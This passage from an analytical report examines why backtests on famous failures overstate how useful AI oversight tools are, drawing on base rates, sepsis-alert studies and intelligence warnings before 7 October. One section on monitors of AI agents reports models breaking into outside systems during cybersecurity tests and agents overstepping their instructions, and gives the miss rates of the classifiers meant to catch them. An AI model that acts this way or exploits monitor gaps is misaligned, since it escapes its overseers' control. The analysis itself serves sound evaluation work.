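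The gap between flagrant and subtle cases is wide in this example, and real gaps may be narrower. According to *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection*, an earlier AI tool for the same heart-valve condition missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. But the example also assumes that all flagrant cases are equally easy for the tool and all subtle ones equally hard. If the cases people discover are the easier ones within each group, the table understates the problem.

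Famous failures can also be harder to foresee than ordinary ones. If overseers notice a danger and stop in time, no disaster follows, so the most obvious dangers may never produce a famous failure. Pearl Harbor is famous partly because the attack surprised so many capable people. A tool that found the danger in a genuine file from 1941, without knowing the outcome, would have done something difficult. Testing on famous cases could therefore make a tool look better or worse than it is, and a tester cannot tell which without a sample of less famous cases.

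### When the tester picks the case, the prompt and the question

A tester who knows the right answer can keep changing the test until the tool finds it. Suppose the tool reviews the Challenger file and puts the seals ninth on its list. The tester adds an instruction to pay attention to physical conditions, and the seals rise to fourth. Another instruction, to give more weight to evidence from past flights, puts them first. Each change sounds sensible, and the tester may believe the tool has improved. But the tester would have kept different instructions if the putty, rather than the seals, had caused the accident.

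Even random changes to the prompt would eventually succeed. If each version had an independent 20% chance of putting the seals first, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real versions are not independent, but they are not random either, because the tester knows the answer. The number of versions the tester tried therefore matters as much as the result of the last one.

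Medical researchers have a similar habit. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* reviewed evaluations in which researchers often chose the cut-off for a positive result after the study was over, which let them pick one that suited the patients they already had.

Small samples make flattering results more likely. *Performance of risk prediction models for pancreatic cancer* compared how well models ranked people by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores varied widely in tests with fewer than 50 cancer cases, and many were above 0.85, while scores in tests with more than 300 cases were around 0.75 to 0.80. The reviewers suspect that the smaller tests overstated the models' performance. A collection of famous failures will rarely include 50 cases, and a demonstration may use only one.

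Choosing the best of several tools on a few cases adds to the problem, because the winner's lead is usually partly due to luck. Paleka and colleagues explain that this is worse when the answers are related. A forecaster who assumes that one party will win an election can get many later political questions right at once, and so beat a more careful forecaster who allowed for both results. Famous failures are an extreme case, since they all have the same answer.

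#### Questions that give away their answers

A test question can reveal its own answer. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester in 2025 includes that question in a set whose answers are already known, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model with access to the test date can infer this without any information about the Queen's health.

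Paleka and colleagues looked for this flaw in existing sets of forecasting questions. One set contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve that early only if the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in this set had resolved early like this, and at least 10% in another set were trivial for a similar reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could already have confirmed every possible answer.

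Questions that testers write from later news reports are flawed in a subtler way, because their details can give away the answer. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, and in detail. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues judged that more than 90% of the questions in that set were too specific in this way, though they call the figure subjective.

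To measure how much such clues could help a model, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and gave it no documents about the events. It got up to 80% right on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. It did much worse on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, scoring 55% and 59%, so questions written before the event seem to contain fewer clues. If a small model does well without evidence, a good score on the same questions may not require foresight, though Paleka and colleagues have not proved that such clues raised the published scores of any forecasting system.

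A question about a famous failure is likely to reflect hindsight. For the Challenger disaster, "Could cold weather stop the seals from working?" is a natural question now. In January 1986, a tester without hindsight would also have had to ask about the other suspected causes and hundreds of parts that worked.

In finance, the same method of writing questions tends to leave out failures. Journalists write less about a company after it closes, so questions based on the news rarely ask about its later results. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2%, or about two, discussed this bias. A tool tested on surviving companies can look good even if it cannot recognise a failing one.

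### What a single case can show

Organisations that face rare disasters cannot wait for a large sample. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how such organisations try to learn from the few events they have. They can examine one event in much more detail, compare several interpretations of it, and study near misses or imagine how events might have gone differently. A single launch involves many decisions, and each can show something about how an organisation handles a warning.

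March and colleagues caution that the methods they describe are not guaranteed to produce agreement, "valid knowledge" or better performance. Organisations also treat some events as critical because of their place in history or their power as metaphors, neither of which makes an event typical. Their account supports using Challenger to think about how oversight fails, but not to estimate how often a tool will succeed.

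Whether a sample is biased also depends on the question. Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) argues that disputes about selection are often disagreements about the appropriate frame of comparison. If a tool will review only projects that are already in serious trouble, famous failures may resemble its future cases fairly well. The test would still need to include some troubled projects that recovered.

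#### Failing an easy case

A famous failure can be good evidence against a tool. The reasoning comes from the study of "most likely" cases, which goes back to the political scientist Harry Eckstein. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) calls his 1975 work pioneering. A theory that fails in the case where it was most likely to hold is in serious difficulty, but success there shows very little, because even a poor theory might have succeeded.

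Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a tool is useful. A useful tool would pass the Challenger test 98% of the time, and a useless one would pass 85% of the time because its training data covers the disaster and the case file is helpful. With these invented numbers, a pass would raise the buyer's estimate only to about 54%, while a failure would lower it to about 12%.

| Result | Chance that the tool is useful | Calculation |
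|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | |
| It passes | 54% | 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.85) |
| It fails | 12% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.15) |

Leakage should make a famous case easier, so a failure counts more heavily against a tool, even though a pass counts for less. If a model that has memorized accounts of the disaster still leaves the seals out of its list of risks, it is unlikely to find an equally serious fault that nobody has written about. This holds only if the case was easy for that tool. The version of ChatGPT that called FTX reputable in 2023 had no information about the collapse and no accounts to examine, so its mistake is much weaker evidence that it would miss a fraud when given the relevant documents. A tool might also fail because the tester masked the file too heavily or gave it unreadable scans.

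#### Other legitimate uses

Famous failures are useful to developers for several purposes that do not require a representative sample.

- **Finding design requirements.** From the Challenger engineers' missing temperature data, and the objection that never reached the top, a designer might conclude that a tool should be able to request missing records and should send serious warnings directly to whoever decides. One case is enough to show that these problems can occur.
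- **Suggesting signs to count.** A disaster can supply the idea that overruled experts are a warning sign. The developer then has to find out how often managers overrule experts on projects that succeed.
- **Finding basic faults.** An old case with a large file will reveal whether the tool can read scanned tables, keep track of dates and finish the job in the time available.
- **Checking that a new version still catches an old case.** Software developers call this a regression test. They keep the file, prompt and scoring rule fixed, and run each version many times. If the old version put the seals first in 19 runs out of 20 and the new one does so in 6, something has gone wrong, and the developers can look for the cause before releasing it. If the new version still puts them first, they have only ruled out that particular fault, since the new model may simply remember the disaster better.

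## False alarms, rarity and the volume of ordinary cases

The fourth premise also requires that a tool not flag sound cases, and in most supervised activities nearly every case is sound. If a tool had flagged even a small fraction of the noise Wohlstetter described, its false alarms would have hidden the few alerts that mattered in 1941.

### Precision when failures are rare

Suppose an agency reviews 10,000 projects a year, 10 of which are heading for disaster. Its oversight tool flags 90% of the projects heading for disaster and 5% of the sound ones. Each year, it correctly flags 9 projects and wrongly flags about 500. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 1.8%.

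Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates. The share of all cases that are heading for failure and flagged is *b* × *s*, and the share that are sound and flagged is (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

precision = *bs* / [*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*] = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995) ≈ 0.018

An alert from this tool is still real evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a project is heading for disaster by *s*/*f*, which is 18. But those odds start at 1 to 999, so the alert raises them only to about 1 to 55.

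For half the alerts to be correct, the two shares in the formula must be equal, which requires *f* = 0.0009 / 0.999, or about 0.09%. The tool would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 55. Better sensitivity alone would not be enough, since a tool that caught all ten failures at the current false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 2%.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | Precision, with 9 correct alerts |
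|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 1% | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.4% | about 40 | 18% |
| 0.09% | about 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 90% |

On a test set in which half the cases are failures, the tool with the 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 95%. A vendor could report that figure honestly, and the agency would still find that 98% of its alerts were wrong.

### What ten correct alerts prove

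Suppose the tool flags ten famous failures out of ten, as a tool that flags everything would. This is weak evidence even of high sensitivity, because a tool that misses a quarter of failures could also get a perfect score. If the true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of flagging all ten is *s*^10. The one-sided 95% lower bound on *s* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. Showing with the same confidence that sensitivity exceeds 90% takes 29 failures without a miss, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. Both calculations assume that the cases are a random sample of failures, but these were chosen because they are famous.

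The same reasoning gives the number of sound cases a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs enough sound cases that a tool with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Solving 0.999^*n* = 0.05, where *n* is the number of sound cases, gives about 3,000. If the tool raises one false alarm, the tester needs about 4,700.

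Even good tools will often fail this standard. A tool with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would produce no alarms on 3,000 sound cases only about 22% of the time. A sensible tester would plan a larger sample and decide beforehand how many alarms to allow.

Sound cases are easier to collect than real failures. The agency in the example reviews 3,000 sound cases in under four months but would wait almost three years for 29 real failures. A test made up only of famous failures leaves out these sound cases.

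### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented example of these problems comes from hospitals. In sepsis, an extreme response to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a patient-record software company, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

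The volume of alerts caused trouble before outsiders had published much about the model's accuracy. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, yet total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, and the study did not measure accuracy. But a hospital that had estimated its alert workload from a quiet month would have badly underestimated it.

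In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of ranking a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5, and the result was "substantially worse" than Epic had reported.

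At standard alert settings the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, figures restated in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024). It flagged 18% of patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the whole 18% as incorrect alerts, but about one in eight was correct.

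Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order can be accurate without giving the doctor new information.

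#### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 were still using the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) reports results from 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. This time the results confirmed the developer's figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

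| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC and a third of Oregon's false-alarm rate, but lower precision than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's sepsis rate, MetroHealth's precision would be about 51%. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a buyer can't calculate the number of false alerts from it. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied between hospitals, from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be useless at another.

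These figures count each hospital visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold as an alert, they found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues examined how much the counting method affects the measured performance of a sepsis prediction model. Their data covered 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts, where the model was running without showing its scores to staff. Counting each hospitalisation once gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. Assessing predictions hour by hour gave an AUC of 0.62 and a precision of about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

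The once-per-patient method relies on hindsight. For a patient who developed sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so the evaluator must already know when the sepsis began. False alerts from earlier in that patient's stay are not counted. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of under five hours against almost seven days for those with sepsis, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

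The Tufts result is worse than the one from the four health systems, where AUCs for individual predictions were 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The figures are not directly comparable, because Tufts used a version that nobody had tuned to its patients, and Tuttle and colleagues looked only eight hours ahead. In both studies most alerts were false, and neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

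### Monitors that review AI agents

AI developers now face the same arithmetic at a far larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, combines figures that Anthropic has disclosed about its own agents. Automated monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand as potentially harmful, or about 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of these a week, after other software has filtered and summarised the flags.

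That is one flag in 2,000. If people spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers, so some automatic filtering is unavoidable. But every filter can discard a correct alert. Three independent filters that each kept 90% of the real problems would together keep 73%.

Anthropic ran a larger search in 2026 after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet and flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts.

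The company also ran a backtest to see which existing safeguards would have caught three of the incidents. The classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three. They triggered while processing the instructions, before the model had done anything, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would presumably have triggered on most properly run exercises too, so their success in the backtest was no reason to switch them on. Anthropic had left them out of its cybersecurity tests because of their "high flag rate".

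There is better evidence for auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. It replaces permission prompts, 93% of which users accept, according to Anthropic. Most of the accepted actions were probably harmless, but prompts that appear so often do little to help users spot a dangerous action.

Anthropic tested the classifier on both ordinary and harmful actions, according to gu-log (2026). On 10,000 real actions, the first stage raised false alarms for 8.5%, and the full system for 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system 17%. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses. A test on failures alone would have made the second stage look like a step backward, because it would have measured only the misses.

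The false-alarm rate is estimated much more precisely than the miss rate. Its 95% confidence interval, based on 10,000 ordinary actions, is about 0.3% to 0.5%, while the interval for the miss rate, based on 52 harmful actions, is about 9% to 30%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is also per action, so an agent that takes 200 actions in a session would trigger at least one false alarm in about 55% of sessions, if the alarms were independent.

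A stricter threshold can reduce the flags to a number people can read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million chats. Even then, 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. The number of flags also doesn't measure how many dangerous chats the model missed.

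### Rare targets and human reviewers

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, who both look for very rare things. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America.

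Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. The cause matters when organising reviews, because shorter shifts might reduce lapses of attention but would do less for a reviewer who has learned not to expect a target.

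The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one raised detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. It interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers.

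For the agency with 10,000 projects, the tool raises the share of failing projects from 0.1% of everything under review to 1.8% of the alerts. This is a large improvement, but it is still close to the condition in which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. If the reviewers dismissed correct alerts at that rate, they would recognise about six of the ten disasters instead of nine. The comparison is loose, because scanning an image for a few seconds is not much like reading a project file, but it suggests that false alarms both waste reviewers' time and make them more likely to dismiss correct alerts. A demonstration on Challenger does not reproduce this condition, because everyone watching already knows there is a target to find.

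### A test at natural rates

A realistic test starts with the cases the tool would review in use, in the order they arrive and with nothing removed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people judge the flagged cases to estimate false alarms and check a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. If the sample overrepresents some kinds of case, the tester has to reweight the results to match the real mix.

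Judging the flagged cases works well, but random checks of the rest reveal very little when failures are rare. In the example, about 9,491 projects go unflagged, and one of them will end in disaster. A random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including it. If checkers find no problems in the sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of failures among unflagged projects is 0.6%. That is equivalent to about 57 missed disasters, though the agency has only ten disasters a year.

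Checking more of the suspicious-looking cases helps somewhat. Suppose the tool scores each project, and the tester checks 300 of the 500 highest-scoring unflagged projects and 200 of the remaining 8,991. Each failure found in the high-scoring group counts as 500/300, or about 1.7 failures, while each one found in the other group counts as 8,991/200, or about 45. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single failure among the low-scoring projects would raise it by about 45.

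#### Planted cases

The practical way to measure sensitivity is therefore to plant cases with known faults among the ordinary ones. A tester might alter the test results in a sound project's file to show a serious defect. Neither the tool nor its users should be able to tell the planted files from the rest. Someone also has to keep a list of them, so that nobody halts a real project over an invented fault.

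Planted cases can test the human reviewers as well as the tool. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies mix deliberately flawed proposals in with those that AI agents submit for human approval, and report the share of flawed proposals that people override. A low share would suggest that the approval is a formality.

Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of the tool's sensitivity but also makes faults more common than reviewers would normally find them. If the tool caught 27 of 30 planted cases, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be only about 76%. Yet adding 30 planted cases to 10,000 projects would raise the share of faulty projects fourfold. About 36 of 536 alerts would involve a real or planted fault, or 6.7% instead of 1.8%, and reviewers might pay more attention than they normally would. The tester should exclude planted cases when calculating precision, and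 spread them over a long period when measuring reviewers' usual performance.

It is also hard to know whether invented faults resemble real ones. A tool may catch all 30 because the people who planted them thought of the same faults as the tool's designers. Having people with different experience write the faults reduces this risk, but none of them will write a fault they haven't imagined.

#### A fixed alert budget

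A tool can't score well by flagging everything if the test limits how many alerts it may raise. Suppose the agency's staff can properly investigate two alerts each working day, or about 500 a year. The tool has to rank the projects, and the tester counts the failures among the top 500. A tool that rates every project as equally alarming has to choose its 500 at random, so it will find about 5% of the failures, or one every two years. The tool in the example finds almost nine a year with the same number of alerts.

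The budget also allows a fair comparison between tools. With one alert a day instead of two, the example tool would find between four and five failures if it could not rank its alerts, and up to nine if it ranked them perfectly. Two tools with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate can therefore find very different numbers of failures within the same budget.

The limit should apply to each day, because alerts arrive unevenly and staff cannot investigate a surge with time left over from a quiet month. The load can change quickly, as it did with the sepsis alerts of spring 2020. Muting alerts to stay within the limit can also make the tool less accurate. Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alerts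 were muting later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

### When the stakes justify false alarms

Advocates of oversight tools can reply that a precision of 1.8% is acceptable if the 9 correct alerts concern disasters, since investigating 500 false alarms a year is worthwhile if it saves a space shuttle. This argument is sound in principle, and whether it holds in a given case depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed disaster.

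With the symbols used for the value of a tool, the alerts are worth having if the harm they avert exceeds the cost of the false ones, leaving aside the cost of running the tool:

9 × *a* × *H* > 499.5 × *C*, or *H*/*C* > 55.5/*a*

If every correct alert averted a disaster, a disaster would have to cost more than about 55 times as much as a false alarm for the alerts to be worth their cost. If only one in four did, the ratio would have to exceed 222. At $20,000 per false alarm, that higher ratio means a disaster costing more than about $4.4 million. Disasters in many of the activities that people want to supervise would cost far more than that, so a buyer should not reject a tool merely because most of its alerts are wrong.

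The same argument appears to justify flagging everything. Investigating all 10,000 projects finds one more failure than the tool does and adds about 9,490 false alarms. If one correct alert in four averts a disaster, the extra alarms are worthwhile when a disaster costs more than about $760 million. If a disaster costs $1 billion, flagging everything saves a net total of about $60 million a year compared with using the tool.

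Like the earlier valuation of a tool that flags every project, this one holds only if people respond as well to each of 10,000 alerts as to each of 509. Each percentage point of *a*, the share of correct alerts that avert a disaster, is worth about $100 million a year if the tool flags everything. If *a* fell from 25% to 24.4%, flagging everything would lose its whole advantage. The studies of rare targets suggest that *a* would fall much further, since the share of alerts that are correct would drop from 1.8% to 0.1%. When disasters are more costly, it is worth accepting more false alarms to prevent them, but each correct alert that people miss also loses more money.

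The harm a false alarm does also depends on how people respond to it. One that takes up an engineer's afternoon does little, while one that leads people to cancel a launch or evacuate a town may do a lot. The case for tolerating many false alarms is strongest when a cheap and reliable second check follows, as when a model rather than a person went through Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Even then, the buyer needs to know how often the second check dismisses a correct alert. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, a vendor who says that the stakes justify a 5% false-alarm rate is claiming that a missed failure is at least 55 times as bad as a false alarm. The buyer can compare that figure with its own estimates before the test begins.

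## From a correct warning to a changed decision

A tool can flag the right case from a fair file, without knowing the outcome and with few false alarms, and still not prevent any failures. The fifth premise is that people would have acted on the warning. In the formula for a tool's value, this premise concerns *a*, the share of correct alerts that avert a failure.

### The value of advice to someone who already has information

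Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of an AI's advice by its effect on a person's decision:

value = expected loss from the best decision without the advice − expected loss from the best decision with it

Suppose a launch board faces a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost $100 million. A delay costs $10 million and would let engineers find and repair any fault. Without a tool, the board launches, at an expected loss of $5 million. It then gets a tool that flags 80% of faulty launches and 10% of sound ones. The tool flags 13.5% of all launches, and delaying those costs $1.35 million when averaged over all launches. Another 1% of launches are faulty but unflagged, which adds $1 million. The expected loss falls to $2.35 million, so the tool is worth $2.65 million per launch.

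If a delay cost $40 million, the same tool would be worth nothing to the board. After a flag, the chance of disaster is about 30%, so launching would cost $30 million on average, still less than a delay. The board would therefore be right to overrule every warning, including the correct ones.

The value is also zero if the tool repeats a warning that the board has already heard and overruled. The board had that information when it decided, so it has no new reason to decide differently, and the expected loss is the same with and without the tool. A tool that repeated the engineers' objection to the Challenger launch would have had no value to the managers who had already overruled it.

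A second warning can change a decision when it rests on independent evidence. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack at 1% and will mobilise if it reaches 20%. An analyst's warning that multiplies the odds by ten raises the chance to about 9%, so they do nothing. A second warning of the same strength, from separate evidence, raises it to about 50%, and they mobilise. Neither warning alone would have changed the decision. But if a tool bases the second warning on the analyst's report, the chance should stay at about 9%.

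People often overlook the difference and treat advice as independent although it rests on evidence they already have. If the officials made this mistake, known as correlation neglect, they would mobilise as if the chance were 50%. In a model of the mistake by Amin and colleagues, the benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, so the advice does harm when the penalty is larger. When the person and the AI share most of their evidence, the model implies that it is best for one of them to decide alone. The model may be too pessimistic because it assumes that people never learn to use the advice better, but it is still a reason to ask how much of a tool's input the board has already read.

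A tester with records of past decisions can try to measure what a tool would add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the most a new source could add to the information people's decisions already reflect. The actual gain may be smaller, since people may ignore the new source or misread it.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters from Gaza attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostage. For more than a year Israeli military intelligence had held a 40-page Hamas plan, code-named Jericho Wall, which the attack followed closely. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a series of warnings and the responses to them. *What went wrong?* (Connecticut Public, 2025) adds details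 from an inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security service.

| Source of the warning | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division, July 2022 | Hamas's invasion plan is the gravest threat facing the defending forces | Senior officials thought Hamas incapable of it |
| "V.", a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, from July 2023 | Elite Hamas battalions are rehearsing the plan twice a week | A lieutenant colonel wrote, "It sounds imaginary to me" |
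| Border sentries, in the final weeks | Near-daily drills, drone flights and attacks on replica villages | Analysts left the reports out of wider assessments |
| A Shin Bet informant | An attack in the week after Yom Kippur | Managers expected more intelligence if the danger was real, and did not pass the report up |
| Phone monitoring, 5 to 7 October | Hamas members activate 45 Israeli SIM cards | Agents noted a similar number a year earlier |

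Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. Hanauer and Connell write that many working-level analysts and sentries correctly judged that a large attack was coming. According to testimony reported in Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, only two or three junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Both accounts may be right if many people reported the drills but few drew the full conclusion. Hanauer and Connell also say that Shin Bet considered its informant credible, whereas *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) describes a new source whose reliability nobody had established. The informant was also slightly wrong about the date, predicting an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell on 25 September. A force that mobilised for that week might have stood down before the attack.

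All these accounts also date from after the attack, when journalists and investigators knew which reports to look for. Nobody has published a count of the equally firm warnings about Hezbollah, Iran or the West Bank that were not followed by an attack.

#### What one more alert could have changed

Hanauer and Connell conclude that Israel would probably have prevented or contained the attack if officials had properly analysed, shared and acted on the information they already had. Herzi Halevi, the military chief of staff at the time, has called it a failure that "could have been prevented", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*. But neither statement shows that another alert would have made officials act. That depends on what the alert contained and who received it.

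An alert telling the lieutenant colonel that Hamas was rehearsing Jericho Wall would have repeated what V. had written. An alert about the SIM cards might have been no better, because a tool that compared the activations with those of the previous year would have found the same reassuring precedent the agents did.

The best opportunity was probably to get existing information to people who lacked it. Halevi says he first learned of the plan after the war began. Ynet reports that some senior officers who reviewed the plan were not told that intelligence had found an earlier version in 2018. People familiar with the inquiry said that if commanders had known Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years, they might have asked for more troops on the border. A tool that searched the archives could have connected the two versions and sent both to the chief of staff. Its value would then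 depend on whether commanders asked for more troops, and the people who said they might have were speaking with knowledge of the attack.

Even officials who took a warning seriously had reasons not to act. According to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*, the military's inquiry found that it failed to raise the alert level partly because it wanted to protect valuable intelligence sources. A tool that only makes the danger more convincing does not reduce the risk to those sources.

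Technology can also make it harder for an analyst's warning to reach a commander. Wagner describes an internal review of V.'s unit, which found that a new system pooled intelligence for analysts to search but ended the practice of sending assessments to senior officers. Analysts then had to know what to look for. Someone backtesting that system would have known what to search for, so the test might have retrieved the right document every time.

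### Betts's argument and a reply

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that major failures of warning come mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts failing to find the relevant facts. Authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", so a failure of intelligence is inseparable from a failure of policy. Betts thought the usual reforms either were impractical, because leaders lack time, or created new problems while solving old ones.

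One of those reforms is the devil's advocate, which is close to the Chief Skeptic that Woolley and McConnell propose. Israel tried this in the weeks before the attack, when the army set up "red teams" to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. Ynet reports that the teams delivered their conclusions at the end of September and largely agreed with that belief. An AI sceptic might have been more independent, but if it relied on the same official assessments, it could easily have reached the same conclusion.

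One reply to Betts is that a tool can change how dissent reaches leaders, even if it discovers nothing. Nurses often find it hard to explain or justify a worry about a patient whose vital signs still look normal, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*. A system called CONCERN therefore estimates the patient's risk from patterns in how nurses use the patient-record system. The nurse's worry then reaches the doctor as a score, without the nurse having to justify it.

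An intelligence agency could do something similar by counting how many sentries independently report the same change, or by sending a repeated objection to someone above the person who rejected it. Wagner argues that analysts who discount such warnings in an assessment should explain why, including which rival explanations they rule out and when their assumptions should be rechecked. Software could require that explanation before an officer closes a warning. The officer might still write "imaginary", but the next reader would see both the warning and the reason for rejecting it.

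Betts argued that giving dissenters equal influence in a debate would strengthen mistaken arguments along with correct ones, and that leaders who are not experts would struggle to choose between experts who disagree. A tool that amplifies every objection would therefore raise the false-alarm rate as well as *a*. It would also depend on people continuing to record their concerns. In August 2026, Gordon and Rubinstein reported in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* that an Israeli campaign group claimed military personnel were still afraid to raise warnings.

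The October case partly supports Betts, because officers read V.'s messages and dismissed them. But it also supports the reply, because the chief of staff had never heard of the plan and so had no chance to dismiss it. Experiments are needed to find out how often a better route for dissent would change a decision.

### People alone, AI alone and people with AI

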